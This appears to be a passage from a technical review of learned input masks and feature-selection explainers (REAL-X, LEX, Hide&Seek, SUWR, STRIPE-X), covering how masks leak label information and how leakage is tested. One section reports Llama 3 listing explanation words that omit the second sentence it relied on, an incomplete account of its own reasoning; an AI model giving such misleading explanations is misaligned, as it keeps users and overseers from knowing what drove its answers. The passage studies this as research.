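Puli and colleagues also tested STRIPE-X on images made of four patches. The two on the left showed a colour, and the two on the right each showed a cat or a dog. If the colour was blue, the upper animal determined the label, and if it was red, the lower one did. Higher scores are better in all three columns:

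| Mask | Leaks | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that counts | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best suggests the answer | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| One colour patch for each label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

ROAR gave two of the leaking masks the same score as the best mask. EVAL-X ranked those two above the mask that always keeps the lower animal. Only STRIPE-X scored all three leaking masks below −0.69.

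The third mask only just failed, though, because the test greatly underestimated its leakage. If the two colours are equally common, and so are cats and dogs, its true leakage is about 0.22 and its score should be below −4. The scores in the table imply an estimate of only 0.02. With the same estimate and α = 10, the mask would have scored about −0.64 and passed. The EVAL-X model was also far from perfect. Colour and animal together determine the label, so the first mask should have scored 0. Puli and colleagues say that α = 20 separated their known leaking masks from their known good ones, but a tester with real data has no such examples for choosing α.

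STRIPE-X also detected leakage in REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to prevent it. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, on every image it selected the animal that determined the label and left out the colour.

### Explanations written by a language model

The test works for any procedure that picks out part of an input, so Puli and colleagues tried it on Llama 3, a language model. They wrote 10,000 short reviews that used one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the movie. A second sentence either ended the review or said to reverse the adjectives. Llama 3 had to say whether the review was positive and list the words it based its answer on. The prompt asked it to list as few words as possible but to include every word it had looked at.

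For a review that called the day "resplendent" and the movie "hollow", Llama 3 listed only "hollow". When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, it listed only "resplendent". Llama 3 left out the second sentence in more than 70% of the data. The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and the estimated leakage was 0.114, giving a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below −0.69.

A reader of these lists would conclude that only one adjective mattered. The prompt asked for few words, which probably encouraged the omission, so the result may not hold for other prompts. The list differs from a built-in mask because Llama 3 received the entire review and nothing forced its answer to depend on the listed words. STRIPE-X shows that the choice of words carried information that the words did not, but it can't show how the model reached its answer.

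### What STRIPE-X costs

STRIPE-X needs two trained models. One is the EVAL-X evaluator, which can score any number of selectors. The other uses the visible feature values, sometimes with the label and sometimes without it, to predict which features the selector chose. If the label improves these predictions, the mask leaks. The tester must retrain the second model for each selector. A generative model that fills in realistic hidden values would avoid the retraining but is harder to build.

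These experiments needed little computing time. The simulations took about 10 minutes on an ordinary processor, and the test on animal images took 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip. The Llama 3 test took less than two hours, including writing the explanations. But the selectors had few masks to choose from, and the Llama 3 test covered only the five most common selections, which accounted for about 81% of the reviews. A selector that keeps 15 of 784 pixels may give almost every image a different mask, which would probably make it much harder to estimate how often it would choose each one.

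A good STRIPE-X score also doesn't rule out feature leakage. The penalty can be zero for the earlier selector that uses hidden noise to choose between two blood pressure readings.

### Comparing a selector with the best possible honest one

The limit that Oosterhuis and colleagues computed for their ten-feature problem gives a test that doesn't depend on a trained evaluator. Their condition for a selector without leakage requires two inputs that look the same after masking to have the same probability of getting that mask. Each of the ten features is 0, 1 or hidden, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible masked inputs, each with one probability. For each of the 1,024 complete inputs, the probabilities of its possible masks must add up to 1.

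The best prediction for a masked input is the average label of all complete inputs that match it. The expected error and number of features are then simple sums, and linear programming finds the probabilities that minimise them. Repeating this for different values of λ gives the lowest error any selector can reach without leakage for each number of features.

L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all had lower errors than this limit allows, so all four must leak. As a check, Oosterhuis and colleagues also tested a method they had designed to be incapable of leakage, and its error stayed close to the limit but did not fall below it. REAL-X's failure is the most informative because its predictor trains on random masks, which many readers would have expected to prevent leakage.

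A selector with an error below the limit is leaking, but the test can miss leaks, because a poor selector can leak and still have a high error. The test is also impractical for real data, because the tester has to know the probability of every input and label. Even 20 binary features give about 3.5 billion possible masked inputs.

The same condition gives a simpler check that works on real data. The tester keeps the features in the mask fixed, changes the hidden ones to other realistic values, and runs the selector again. If the probability of the original mask changes even once, the selector leaks. For the chest-pain patient, lowering troponin from 80 to 10 reveals the leak. Lowering it only to 60 leaves the mask unchanged, so a tester who stopped there would miss the leak. Proving that a mask is free of leakage this way requires checking every combination of hidden values.

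### Data with known answers

When researchers generate the data themselves, they know which features determine the label and can compare them with the features the mask keeps. They usually report the true positive rate, which is the share of relevant features that the mask keeps, and the false discovery rate, which is the share of kept features that are irrelevant. Both are needed, because a mask that keeps every feature has a perfect true positive rate. On the fourth synthetic dataset, REAL-X kept 99.9% of the relevant features, but 41.9% of the features it kept were irrelevant.

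Comparing these rates with prediction quality can reveal leakage. In the second dataset, the label depends on features 3 to 6. In tests by Oosterhuis and colleagues, INVASE kept exactly those four features and had an AUROC of 0.873. L2X had nearly the same AUROC, 0.872, but kept only 44.6% of those features, little more than the 36% expected from four random picks. L2X probably predicted this well because its choice of features carried information about the label.

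Comparing a mask with the known list of features that determine the label can mislead, because the model may have learned to use other features. A network without feature selection scored only 0.558 on the fourth dataset, so it can't have been using the relevant features well. A mask that accurately described that network would differ from the list and get a low score. The comparison is most convincing for models that predict almost as well as the data allow.

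### Random masks as a control

A random mask contains no information about the model or the label, so any useful mask should do better than a random one. SFR Net's deletion test made this comparison. However, the comparison can detect only useless masks, not masks that leak the label, because a mask that encodes the label also beats a random one easily, as L2X's one-pixel masks would.

The control must also have the same shape as the mask under test, so a learned mask that marks one compact region should be compared with random masks that do the same. Song and colleagues ran ROAR on photographs of 200 bird species with two kinds of random mask, one made of scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle. With half of each image removed, the retrained network was 71% accurate when scattered pixels were missing and 28% when a rectangle was missing. The rectangle is therefore a far better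 explanation by ROAR's standard, although neither mask contains any information about the model. Blurring the importance scores, which makes masks more like blocks, also improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78.

The comparison between learned and random masks also depends on how much the model can adapt to them. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* compares learned and random gates on attention, not input masks, in a 28-layer language model. With all the attention layers frozen, perplexity was 31.6 points lower with learned gates than with random ones. When eight layers could train along with the gates, the difference shrank to 6.9 points. Random input masks need their own predictor, because one trained only on learned masks will do badly on unfamiliar random ones and make the learned masks look better than they are.

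### Agreement with people

The last kind of evidence is agreement between a mask and what people consider important. Lei and colleagues compared their selected words with sentences that annotators had marked, and medical researchers often compare image explanations with outlines drawn by doctors. Agreement shows that people find the mask plausible, but not that the model used those features, since the annotators and doctors don't know how the model works.

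Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured both properties on brain scans. They trained one network to identify three types of tumour, and a second with an extra loss that made its heatmaps more consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The heatmap's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 27.24% of scans for the first network and 36.02% for the second. The share of the heatmap's total weight inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%.

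They also changed the images in order of the heatmap's scores and recorded the network's output. The results were mixed:

| Test | Ordinary training | With the extra loss | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring important pixels first | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deleting important pixels first | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Removing important regions first | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

The heatmaps agreed better with the doctors' outlines, but there was no consistent sign that they described the network better. The outlines may also be a poor guide, because earlier work found that a model can predict the type of tumour in this dataset from parts of the scan outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, yet the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. The heatmaps may have been wrong, or they may have correctly shown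 that the networks were using something other than the tumour. The study used Grad-CAM heatmaps, not learned input masks, and had only one dataset and one random seed. Its three tests of the network's output also have the usual problems of deleting parts of an image. The study is a good reason to measure agreement with the outlines separately from how well a heatmap describes the network, but it is weak evidence about how often the two differ.

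The two radiologists' ranking of chest X-ray masks, in which ties were allowed, makes a similar comparison possible:

| Method | Average rank (1 is best) | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 1.08 | 70.3% |
| BASE-X | 2.29 | 51.7% |
| INVASE | 2.85 | 52.3% |
| L2X | 3.57 | 54.0% |

REAL-X did best with both the radiologists and EVAL-X, which is good evidence that its masks showed useful parts of the image. EVAL-X's predictions from the other three methods' masks were little better than chance, yet the radiologists clearly preferred BASE-X to INVASE and INVASE to L2X. Some masks evidently looked more like a reasonable diagnosis even though EVAL-X could predict little from the pixels they showed.

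REAL-X's near-perfect rank doesn't establish that its masks were faithful, because the radiologists saw only the selected regions and could not tell why the selector had chosen them. A selector could detect an enlarged heart from a part of the X-ray that the mask hides, then reveal the edges of the heart, and a radiologist would have good reason to rank that mask first.

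## Training methods meant to stop leakage

L2X and INVASE leak because their predictors train on the selector's masks and learn what each choice of features implies about the label. The most direct remedy is to train the predictor on masks that the selector did not choose.

### REAL-X: a predictor trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues used this approach in REAL-X. Its predictor trains like EVAL-X, on inputs with each feature shown or hidden at random. The selector's separate loss is the predictor's error on the selected features plus λ for each open gate. This loss updates only the selector's weights, so the predictor never learns from a mask that the selector chose. Jethani and colleagues found that fully training the predictor first works about as well as updating the two networks in turn.

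A code that reserves one pixel for each digit fails in REAL-X because the predictor never learns which pixel stands for a 3. REAL-X trains the selector's hard gates with REBAR, which starts from the same score-function estimate as INVASE and uses a soft version of the mask to reduce the noise in that estimate.

On handwritten digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate with its own predictor and 86.7% accurate under EVAL-X. BASE-X, the jointly trained control, fell to 56.9% under EVAL-X, so the change in training accounts for most of the improvement. On chest X-rays, REAL-X's accuracy fell only from 75.0% to 70.3%, while a model that saw the whole image reached 78.0%.

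EVAL-X isn't a fully independent check on REAL-X here, because it is trained the same way. Two perfectly trained networks would agree, so the seven-point fall on the digits means that at least one was imperfect. The selector was trained against one network's errors and probably learned to pick pixels that this network weights too heavily.

Training on random masks also makes the predictor's task much harder. With eleven features there are 2,048 possible masks, and each one comes up about 4,900 times in 1,000 passes over 10,000 samples. An image of a digit has 784 pixels, and random masks leave about 392 of them visible and practically never fewer than 300, so the predictor isn't trained on the sparse masks that make useful explanations. Ellinson and colleagues found that REAL-X quickly lost accuracy as λ rose, and they suggest that this gap in its training is the reason.

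The placeholder for a hidden feature is another difficulty. Jethani and colleagues recommend a value that never occurs in the data, but *Explainability as statistical inference* points out that their experiments used 0, which lies inside the data's range. In an image of a digit, 0 is a black pixel. In a column of continuous measurements, exactly 0 would mean "hidden" and 0.001 would be a real reading, so the best prediction can jump between them, and neural networks approximate such jumps badly. Following the recommendation may not help, because in the same paper's tests of placeholders from −10 to 9 on one of the synthetic datasets with a switch, performance dropped sharply outside the range from −1 to 1.

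### Why papers disagree about REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues write that separate training makes it impossible to predict from encoded selections, and Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage. Yet in the ten-feature test by Oosterhuis and colleagues, REAL-X reached a lower error than any selector can without leakage. The two sides describe different parts of the system. REAL-X stops the predictor from learning a code, but its selector still reads every feature before choosing which ones to show.

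The selector can therefore choose with hindsight. It can work out the likely label from the full input, then show the values that lead the predictor to that label. Take the earlier example of two independent features, each 0 or 1, whose sum is the label. A predictor trained on random masks with squared error learns to output 1 when it sees nothing, 1.5 when it sees a single 1, and 0.5 when it sees a single 0. With λ = 0.5, the selector with the lowest loss behaves like this:

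| Features | Label | Features shown | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | One | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | One | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The masks show half a feature on average, and the average error is 0.125. Without leakage, the lowest possible error for that average is 0.375. The predictor outputs 1 for an empty mask because 1 is the average label, not because it is decoding the mask. The selector shows it an empty mask only when 1 is correct. A perfectly trained evaluator of the EVAL-X kind would make the same predictions, so it would not detect the leakage.

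The selector reads both features before it produces the empty mask, so someone who knows how it behaves could infer from the mask that exactly one feature is 1. The predictor never uses this information about the hidden features, and an ordinary reader wouldn't notice it. That reader would reasonably conclude that the model had no evidence and fell back on the average.

The implementations don't explain the disagreement either. Oosterhuis and colleagues wrongly describe REAL-X as adding noise to the selector's masks. If they had trained the predictor that way, it could have learned a code, and their test would have had little bearing on REAL-X. But they adapted the published REAL-X code, and the change they report to its objective was to replace cross-entropy with squared error, because their labels are numbers, not classes. The table above assumes an ideal predictor trained on random masks,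 and the system still leaks. Poor tuning can't explain the result, since it would normally raise the error rather than push it below the limit.

Ellinson and colleagues also used the published code, but their evidence on leakage is how often REAL-X selected the switch, feature 11, which it did in every sample. This improves on INVASE, but the outcome can depend on λ. In the three-bit example, where c determines whether the label follows a or b, an ideal REAL-X predictor has an average error of 0.33 if the mask keeps c and the relevant bit, and 0.44 if it keeps only the relevant bit. For any λ between about 0.12 and 0.25, the best selector drops c.

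The predictor would then still be right 90% of the time, although Jethani and colleagues state that it can't predict accurately from masks that omit such a feature. Puli and colleagues observed this behaviour when they limited REAL-X to one image patch. REAL-X therefore prevents leakage in which the predictor learns a private code, but it does not guarantee that hidden features had no influence on the output.

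### LEX: filling the gaps with plausible values

Statisticians with gaps in a table often fill each gap several times with plausible values, analyse every completed table and average the results. This is called multiple imputation. *Explainability as statistical inference* applies it to masks in a method called LEX. Suppose the mask shows that the chest-pain patient is 67 and has a heart scan score of 8. An imputation model draws values for troponin and the X-ray that are plausible for such a patient, perhaps 95 and 3 the first time and 60 and 5 the next. The predictor receives a complete record each time, and LEX averages its predictions:

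p(label | visible values) = average over draws of p(label | visible values, drawn values)

Filling the masked features with drawn values leaves no placeholder for the predictor to detect. If the draws are realistic, the filled records resemble a model's normal inputs, so the predictor can also be a fixed model that someone wants to explain. REAL-X, by contrast, has to train a special predictor that can handle missing features.

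The quality of the filled-in values depends on the imputation model. For digits, the paper fitted a mixture of simple distributions, one for each typical kind of image. For face photographs, it used a generative neural network and also tried copying the missing pixels from another image picked at random. Training used ten sampled masks for each input but only one set of filled-in values for each mask.

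One experiment placed a handwritten digit beside a picture of a piece of clothing, in random order, with the digit as the label. The clothing pixels carry no information about the digit, so a selector that keeps them is either making mistakes or using them as a code. With about 10% of the pixels selected, LEX picked fewer clothing pixels than the versions that replaced unselected pixels with zeros, while still predicting well. It also did better on the synthetic dataset where five features always matter, when the number of selected features was close to five.

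On the face photographs, where the task was to recognise a smile, LEX did no better than a constant fill in either selection or accuracy. The paper's REAL-X results come from a modified version, which uses REAL-X's fill and predictor training within LEX but makes the selector keep a fixed share of the features. The original REAL-X instead penalises each open gate, so the comparison is a fair test of ways to fill gaps but not of REAL-X as published.

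LEX doesn't restrict what the selector reads, so the selector can still choose with hindsight. In the two-feature example, a predictor that adds its inputs would average 1 over many random fillings of an empty mask. The selector could then use the same masks as under REAL-X and get the same errors.

### Hide&Seek: mixing features with random draws

Ellinson and colleagues wanted a method that trains selector and predictor together, like L2X, but gives the predictor no recognisable gaps. In Hide&Seek, the predictor receives a mixture for each feature:

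z = m × x + (1 − m) × x̂

Here x is the real value, m is a soft gate between 0 and 1, and x̂ is a random draw from the feature's own distribution, taken in practice from the same column of another training sample. If the heart scan score is 8, its gate is 0.9 and the draw is 3, the predictor receives 7.5. If the gate is 0, the predictor receives 3, which could easily be a real score. The formula is differentiable with respect to m, so the prediction error can train the selector directly.

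The mixture also makes it harder to leak a value by scaling it down with a small gate. If the gate is 0.1, multiplying the result by ten gives x + 9x̂, where the random draw usually obscures the real value.

So that useful gates don't close too early, the penalty on open gates starts near zero and rises with the square of the training time:

λₜ = (t/T)² × λ_max

T is the number of passes over the data, and t is the current pass. The synthetic data settings are 500 passes and a maximum λ of 0.3, so λ is 0.003 after 50 passes, 0.075 after 250 and 0.3 at the end. Averaged over the six synthetic datasets, the masks kept 97.7% of the relevant features with this schedule, 78.4% when λ rose in a straight line, and 38.3% when it rose with the square root of time.

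Here is how the method compared with INVASE and REAL-X:

| Method | Samples in which it kept the switch | Run time | Approximate number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 5 seconds | 3,000 |
| REAL-X | 100% | 1 minute 16 seconds | 57,000 |
| INVASE | 51% | 1 hour 18 minutes 52 seconds | 100,000 |

The first column gives the typical result on the three datasets with a switch. The run times cover both training and explaining. They differ partly for reasons unrelated to the method, since INVASE made 10,000 passes over the data while the other two made 500, and Hide&Seek's networks are far smaller. Still, a small network can give users a quick answer.

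Results were more mixed on records of 30,000 credit-card customers, where Ellinson and colleagues generated the labels themselves and made age the switch. On the three tasks with a switch, Hide&Seek kept 87%, 96% and 87% of the relevant features, compared with 58%, 80% and 73% for INVASE and 63%, 79% and 48% for REAL-X. But on a task without a switch, where the same four features always matter, INVASE kept all four and Hide&Seek kept only 67%. Many columns in these records, such as the bills for successive months, are nearly identical.

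### What Hide&Seek's guarantee requires

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the filled input has the same distribution as a real input, because the predictor then can't distinguish real values from replacements. Their argument requires hard gates and replacements that fit the visible values, but Hide&Seek as they built it has neither.

Soft gates change the distribution of the data. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1, an equal mixture of its real value and a random draw has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the predictor can detect that the feature was mixed. Soft gates also let part of the real value through. Hide&Seek reports a feature as important only if its gate is above 0.5, but if a normally distributed feature with mean 0 has a gate of 0.4, the sign of the mixture still matches the sign of the real value about 69% of the time.

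A yes-or-no feature is worse. Coded as 1 or 0 and given a gate of 0.1, it produces one of four mixtures:

| Real value | Random draw | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four are different, so a predictor can recover the real value exactly, even though the mask marks the feature as off. The switch in the synthetic tests was normally distributed, so those tests couldn't have revealed this problem.

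The second departure is that Hide&Seek draws each replacement from the feature's own distribution and ignores the visible values. Suppose a patient's two blood pressure readings are 150 and 148, and the mask hides the second. Hide&Seek might replace it with 95. Real readings taken together rarely differ that much, so the predictor could learn that a mismatch means one value is a replacement. A draw conditioned on the visible reading would give something near 150.

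Ellinson and colleagues consider this hard to exploit, because the predictor would first have to learn how all the features vary together. Their evidence supports this, though they ran each setting only once per dataset. With correlations of up to 0.9 between every pair of features, Hide&Seek still kept the switch in at least 99.4% of samples. They also tried Model-X knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features designed to preserve their correlations. The masks were about as good on five of the six synthetic datasets, but on the sixth they kept 89% of the relevant features, down from 98% with the simple draws, so the simple draws remained the better choice.

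Even hard gates and conditional draws don't rule out leakage as defined earlier, because the proof assumes that the set of kept features is fixed in advance. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that the selector's dependence on the data breaks the knockoff guarantee, but the same dependence undermines their own argument.

The three-bit example shows why. The bits are independent, so a coin flip is a correct conditional draw. Suppose the selector uses a hard gate to keep only the bit that c points to, and coin flips replace the other two. The filled inputs then have the same distribution as the real ones. When the first two bits are equal, the predictor knows the value of the relevant bit, because one of them is the original, but when they differ it can only guess.

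Its average error is then 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the best one-feature selector without leakage, which always keeps the same bit. With an ordinary placeholder, the predictor could detect which bit was open, and the error would be 0.33. Realistic draws therefore remove nearly two thirds of the benefit of leaking. Some benefit remains because c still influences the prediction through the selector's choice, even though the predictor can't detect the mask and the mask never shows c.

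### Noise masks for images

Formby and colleagues apply a similar mixture to images. A network called a U-Net reads the whole image and outputs a soft mask, and random noise replaces part of each pixel:

masked image = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ noise

The noise has the same average brightness and spread as the whole image. An ordinary image classifier, ResNet-18, trains together with the U-Net on both masked and complete images. The loss includes terms for sparse and smooth masks and a consistency term that penalises differences between the classifier's internal representations of the masked and complete images.

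The masks preserve most of what the classifier needs. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the new system was 69.8% accurate on complete images and 68.0% on masked ones, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18. On lung scans, it was 71.2% accurate on both complete and masked images, compared with 72.0% for the ordinary network.

The paper makes a stronger claim, that the masks give "a direct guarantee about the information available to the classifier". Formby and colleagues acknowledge that the masks show sufficient evidence, but not everything that contributed to the prediction. Even this narrower guarantee fails, for several reasons.

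The U-Net sees the whole image, so hidden regions can affect the mask's shape. The noise doesn't conceal that shape, because its pixels vary independently while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike. The classifier trains on these masks and can learn which classes their outlines indicate. Rong and colleagues showed how much an outline can convey with a network that classified small photographs from the masks alone.

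The noise also contains information about the hidden pixels. Suppose a bird with an average brightness of 0.3 fills half of a photograph, and the mask hides the other half, which is snow with an average of 0.9. The noise is centred on the average of the whole image, 0.6. A classifier can average the noise over thousands of pixels, compare the result with the bird's brightness and infer that the hidden background is bright. Using noise with the same average for every image would prevent this inference.

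Soft gates also let through part of the hidden picture. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the average gate value was about 0.5. The consistency term rewards the system for preserving the classifier's description of the complete image, including the background. If the outline or the noise helps with that, training encourages the system to use it.

The trained system may not depend on a code, since the smoothness penalty discourages the scattered pixels that L2X used, and many of the published masks follow the outlines of objects. Formby and colleagues restored and removed pixels in order of their gate values and compared the result with Occlusion, which scores each region by blanking it out. Their masks did slightly better when they restored pixels (57.5 against 57.2) and better when they removed them (16.0 against 18.7, where lower is better). But the paper's experiments can't show whether the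 system depends on a code, because they used its own classifier, which would recognise any code it had learned. A separate classifier trained on random masks with the same kind of noise would be a better test.

### SUWR: choosing only from what is already visible

In all the methods so far, the selector reads the complete input. Oosterhuis and colleagues removed that access in SUWR, short for "sequential unmasking without reversion". It builds each mask in steps:

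1. All gates start closed.
2. The selector reads the visible features and decides whether to stop.
3. If it continues, it uses the same visible features to choose which gate to open next.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the selector stops or reaches a fixed limit, and the predictor then uses the visible features.

Once a gate opens, it cannot close. For the chest-pain patient, the selector might open the gate for troponin first. Because the value is 80, it then opens the heart scan, then age, and stops. If troponin had been 10, it would have opened the X-ray instead of the scan. The mask includes troponin in both cases.

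The proof that SUWR doesn't leak follows these steps. The probability of the patient's mask comes from multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices:

P(troponin first) × P(continue and open scan | troponin = 80) × P(continue and open age | troponin = 80, scan = 8) × P(stop | all three values)

The X-ray score does not appear in this product, so changing it can't change the mask's probability. If the selector can reach the same mask in several orders, the mask's probability is the sum of those orders' probabilities, each of which depends only on features in the mask. The sum therefore also depends only on those features, which is exactly the condition for having neither label leakage nor feature leakage. This guarantee comes from how the selector works, so it holds regardless of how well the networks are trained.

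The selector must make its first choice before it sees any of the patient's measurements. To tailor that choice to the patient, it would have to read a measurement beforehand. If the mask hid that measurement, the choice would leak information about it, and if the mask showed it, that measurement would have been the real first choice. Training can still find the best first feature for the population as a whole, but the probability of choosing it must be the same for every patient. On the synthetic datasets with a switch, SUWR consistently learned to select feature 11 first.

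Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every selector that doesn't leak when all combinations of feature values can occur, but they haven't proved it. When some combinations are impossible, a selector can do better than SUWR without leaking. Suppose exactly one of three features is always 1 and the others are 0. A mask that shows only the 1 leaks nothing, because a reader who sees it knows that the other two are 0. SUWR can't always produce this mask, since it may reveal a 0 first and can't hide it again.

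On the three synthetic datasets with a switch, SUWR kept the switch in every sample and predicted better than the other methods. The first row shows the AUROC of a predictor that received exactly the relevant features:

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant features only | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.902 |
| SUWR | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.896 |
| INVASE | 0.792 | 0.780 | 0.877 |
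| REAL-X | 0.748 | 0.774 | 0.842 |

Leakage gave the other methods an advantage in the ten-feature test, but that test used the same inputs for training and evaluation, while this one used new samples. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that a system that can leak has more ways to memorise its training data. That is plausible, but the methods also train differently, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Ellinson and colleagues didn't include SUWR in their comparison, so these results can't show whether it predicts better than Hide&Seek.

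SUWR's masks also record the order in which features were revealed. For a photograph of a sandal, the mask shows that the predictor was already right after the third patch and that the selector revealed more patches before stopping. A user can be sure that only the visible patches affected the prediction, a sole-influence claim that the other methods do not guarantee.

The features SUWR keeps can still include irrelevant ones. Its first choice is blind and stays in the mask even if it turns out to be useless for a particular sample. On the first of the three datasets, a fifth of the features SUWR kept were irrelevant.

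The method is also slower to use than one that outputs a mask in a single pass, because the selector has to run again before each new choice. Revealing 50 pixels one at a time takes 50 rounds. On pictures of clothing, Oosterhuis and colleagues revealed a square of nine pixels in each round, which takes fewer rounds and makes the masks easier to read. The explanation is coarser, however, because the selector must reveal all nine pixels even if only one is useful.

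## Whether masking removes noise or hides it

Yang and colleagues masked inputs both to get short explanations and to stop neural networks from fitting noise in small medical datasets. Someone who sees a short mask may assume that the model no longer relies on noise, but this is hard to assess because researchers use "noise" and related terms for three different things.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 136 chest-pain patients to predict which patients will die. A noise feature carries no information about the label, like the last digit of a patient's record number. A chance pattern predicts the label in the training data but not in new data. For example, the training patients whose record numbers end in 7 might happen to have died more often. A meaningless signal predicts the label in new data too, but people wouldn't recognise it as evidence. For example, an intensive-care unit's scanner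 might leave a faint pixel pattern on every image, and patients in that unit die more often.

In a table with 5,748 columns of pure noise, about 287 would pass a standard 5% significance test by chance. A model that fits these chance patterns does worse on new samples, so a developer can catch the problem by testing its accuracy on them. But a real but meaningless signal doesn't lower that accuracy, at least while the new samples come from the same hospital.

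### The argument that masking removes noise

The argument has four premises:

1. Noise features make a predictor less accurate on new samples, because it fits chance patterns in them.
2. A sparsity penalty closes the gates of noise features, because keeping them doesn't reduce the error by more than λ.
3. A predictor that receives fewer features has fewer chance patterns to fit.
4. A feature with a closed gate no longer affects the output.

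The last premise is false for any selector that reads the whole input, because a masked feature can still change which gates open. Experiments provide evidence about the other three premises.

### What noise features cost a predictor

The synthetic benchmark is the cleanest test of whether noise features do harm. In one of its datasets, each sample has eleven independent features, and the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(x₁x₂)). The other nine features are noise. When x₁ is 1, the label is 1 in 27% of cases if x₂ is also 1, and in 73% if x₂ is −1. Neither feature helps predict the label on its own, so a network has to find the right pair among 55 possible pairs, using labels that are partly random.

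Oosterhuis and colleagues trained one network on all eleven features and another on the relevant ones alone, with 10,000 samples each. These are the AUROC scores on new samples for the three datasets without a switch feature, along with two methods that select features:

| Relevant features | All eleven | Relevant only | INVASE | SUWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.578 | 0.700 | 0.692 | 0.700 |
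| 3 to 6 | 0.789 | 0.895 | 0.873 | 0.895 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.854 | 0.903 | 0.883 | 0.903 |

Removing noise features can improve predictions. On one dataset, nine noise features lowered the score from 0.700 to 0.578, even with 10,000 training samples. INVASE kept no irrelevant features and recovered 93% of the loss. SUWR recovered all of it, and its gain can't come from a code in the mask because its selector reads only the features it has already revealed.

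These results support feature selection in general more than they support per-sample masks, because in all three datasets the same features matter for every sample. Ellinson and colleagues tried a random forest, which ranks the features once for the whole dataset. It picked exactly the right features on all three datasets when they gave it the number to pick.

The gaps are wider on the datasets with a switch. On one of them, the score is 0.558 with all features and 0.818 with the relevant ones. But on these datasets, the ideal mask's pattern of open gates also shows which rule applies to the sample, which the network would otherwise have to infer. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of removing noise.

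Some theory supports selecting features separately for each sample. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) studies models that route each input to one of several small networks, or experts. In its linear version, the features come in blocks, only one block matters for each sample, and every feature has random measurement noise. A predictor that uses all the blocks therefore takes in noise from blocks that contain no signal. Suppose there are two blocks of one feature each, both equally likely to matter, and the signal and the noise each have a variance of 1. By the paper's formulas, the lowest possible squared error is 0.67 for a linear predictor that uses both blocks and 0.50 for one that uses only the right block.

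This comparison assumes that the router always chooses the right block, although it has to choose based on the noisy features. Sun and colleagues also show that the advantage can reverse when the router chooses wrongly. A selector misled by noise would presumably have the same problem.

### Whether training closes the right gates

Training keeps a feature on if doing so reduces *training* error by more than the sparsity penalty λ. A noise feature can meet this threshold if it happens to correlate strongly with the target in the training data. A reconstruction term makes this worse by rewarding the selector for keeping noise that the decoder can't predict.

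With independent features and 10,000 samples, the penalty works well. On the three synthetic tasks with a switch, only 3% to 4% of the features that Hide&Seek kept were irrelevant. The credit-card records were much harder, even though the formulas for the labels were the same. Here is how the median false discovery rate changed from the independent features to the credit data:

| Features the switch chooses between | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
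|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 or 3–6 | 4% → 34% | 4% → 31% | 15% → 35% |
| 1–2 or 7–10 | 3% → 28% | 1% → 28% | 9% → 41% |
| 3–6 or 7–10 | 4% → 39% | 9% → 31% | 4% → 38% |

About a third of the features in a typical Hide&Seek mask were irrelevant, meaning the formula that determined the label didn't use them. INVASE's masks had an equal or slightly smaller share of irrelevant features but missed more of the relevant ones, so Hide&Seek had the better F1 score on all three tasks.

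Many of these false discoveries probably aren't noise features, though, because many columns are nearly identical. If the formula uses the August bill and the mask shows the September one, that counts as an error, even though the September bill predicts the label almost as well. This mask misleads someone who wants to know what determines the label, but it still gives the predictor useful information.

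On the credit task where features 3 to 6 always matter, INVASE selected features better than Hide&Seek but made worse predictions. INVASE kept no irrelevant features and had a perfect F1 score of 100, while 26% of the features Hide&Seek kept were irrelevant and its F1 was 67. INVASE's average AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.885 for Hide&Seek. On the task where features 1 and 2 matter, INVASE's masks were again perfect, but its AUROC was 0.601, compared with 0.664 for Hide&Seek.

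The same mismatch appears on the benchmark with independent features. When features 3 to 6 determined the label, REAL-X kept all four and about one irrelevant feature, but its AUROC was 0.794, barely above the 0.789 of the network without selection. L2X predicted much better on the same data, even though its masks were far worse. A masked model's predictive performance is therefore a poor guide to how much noise its mask removed.

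### Small samples with thousands of features

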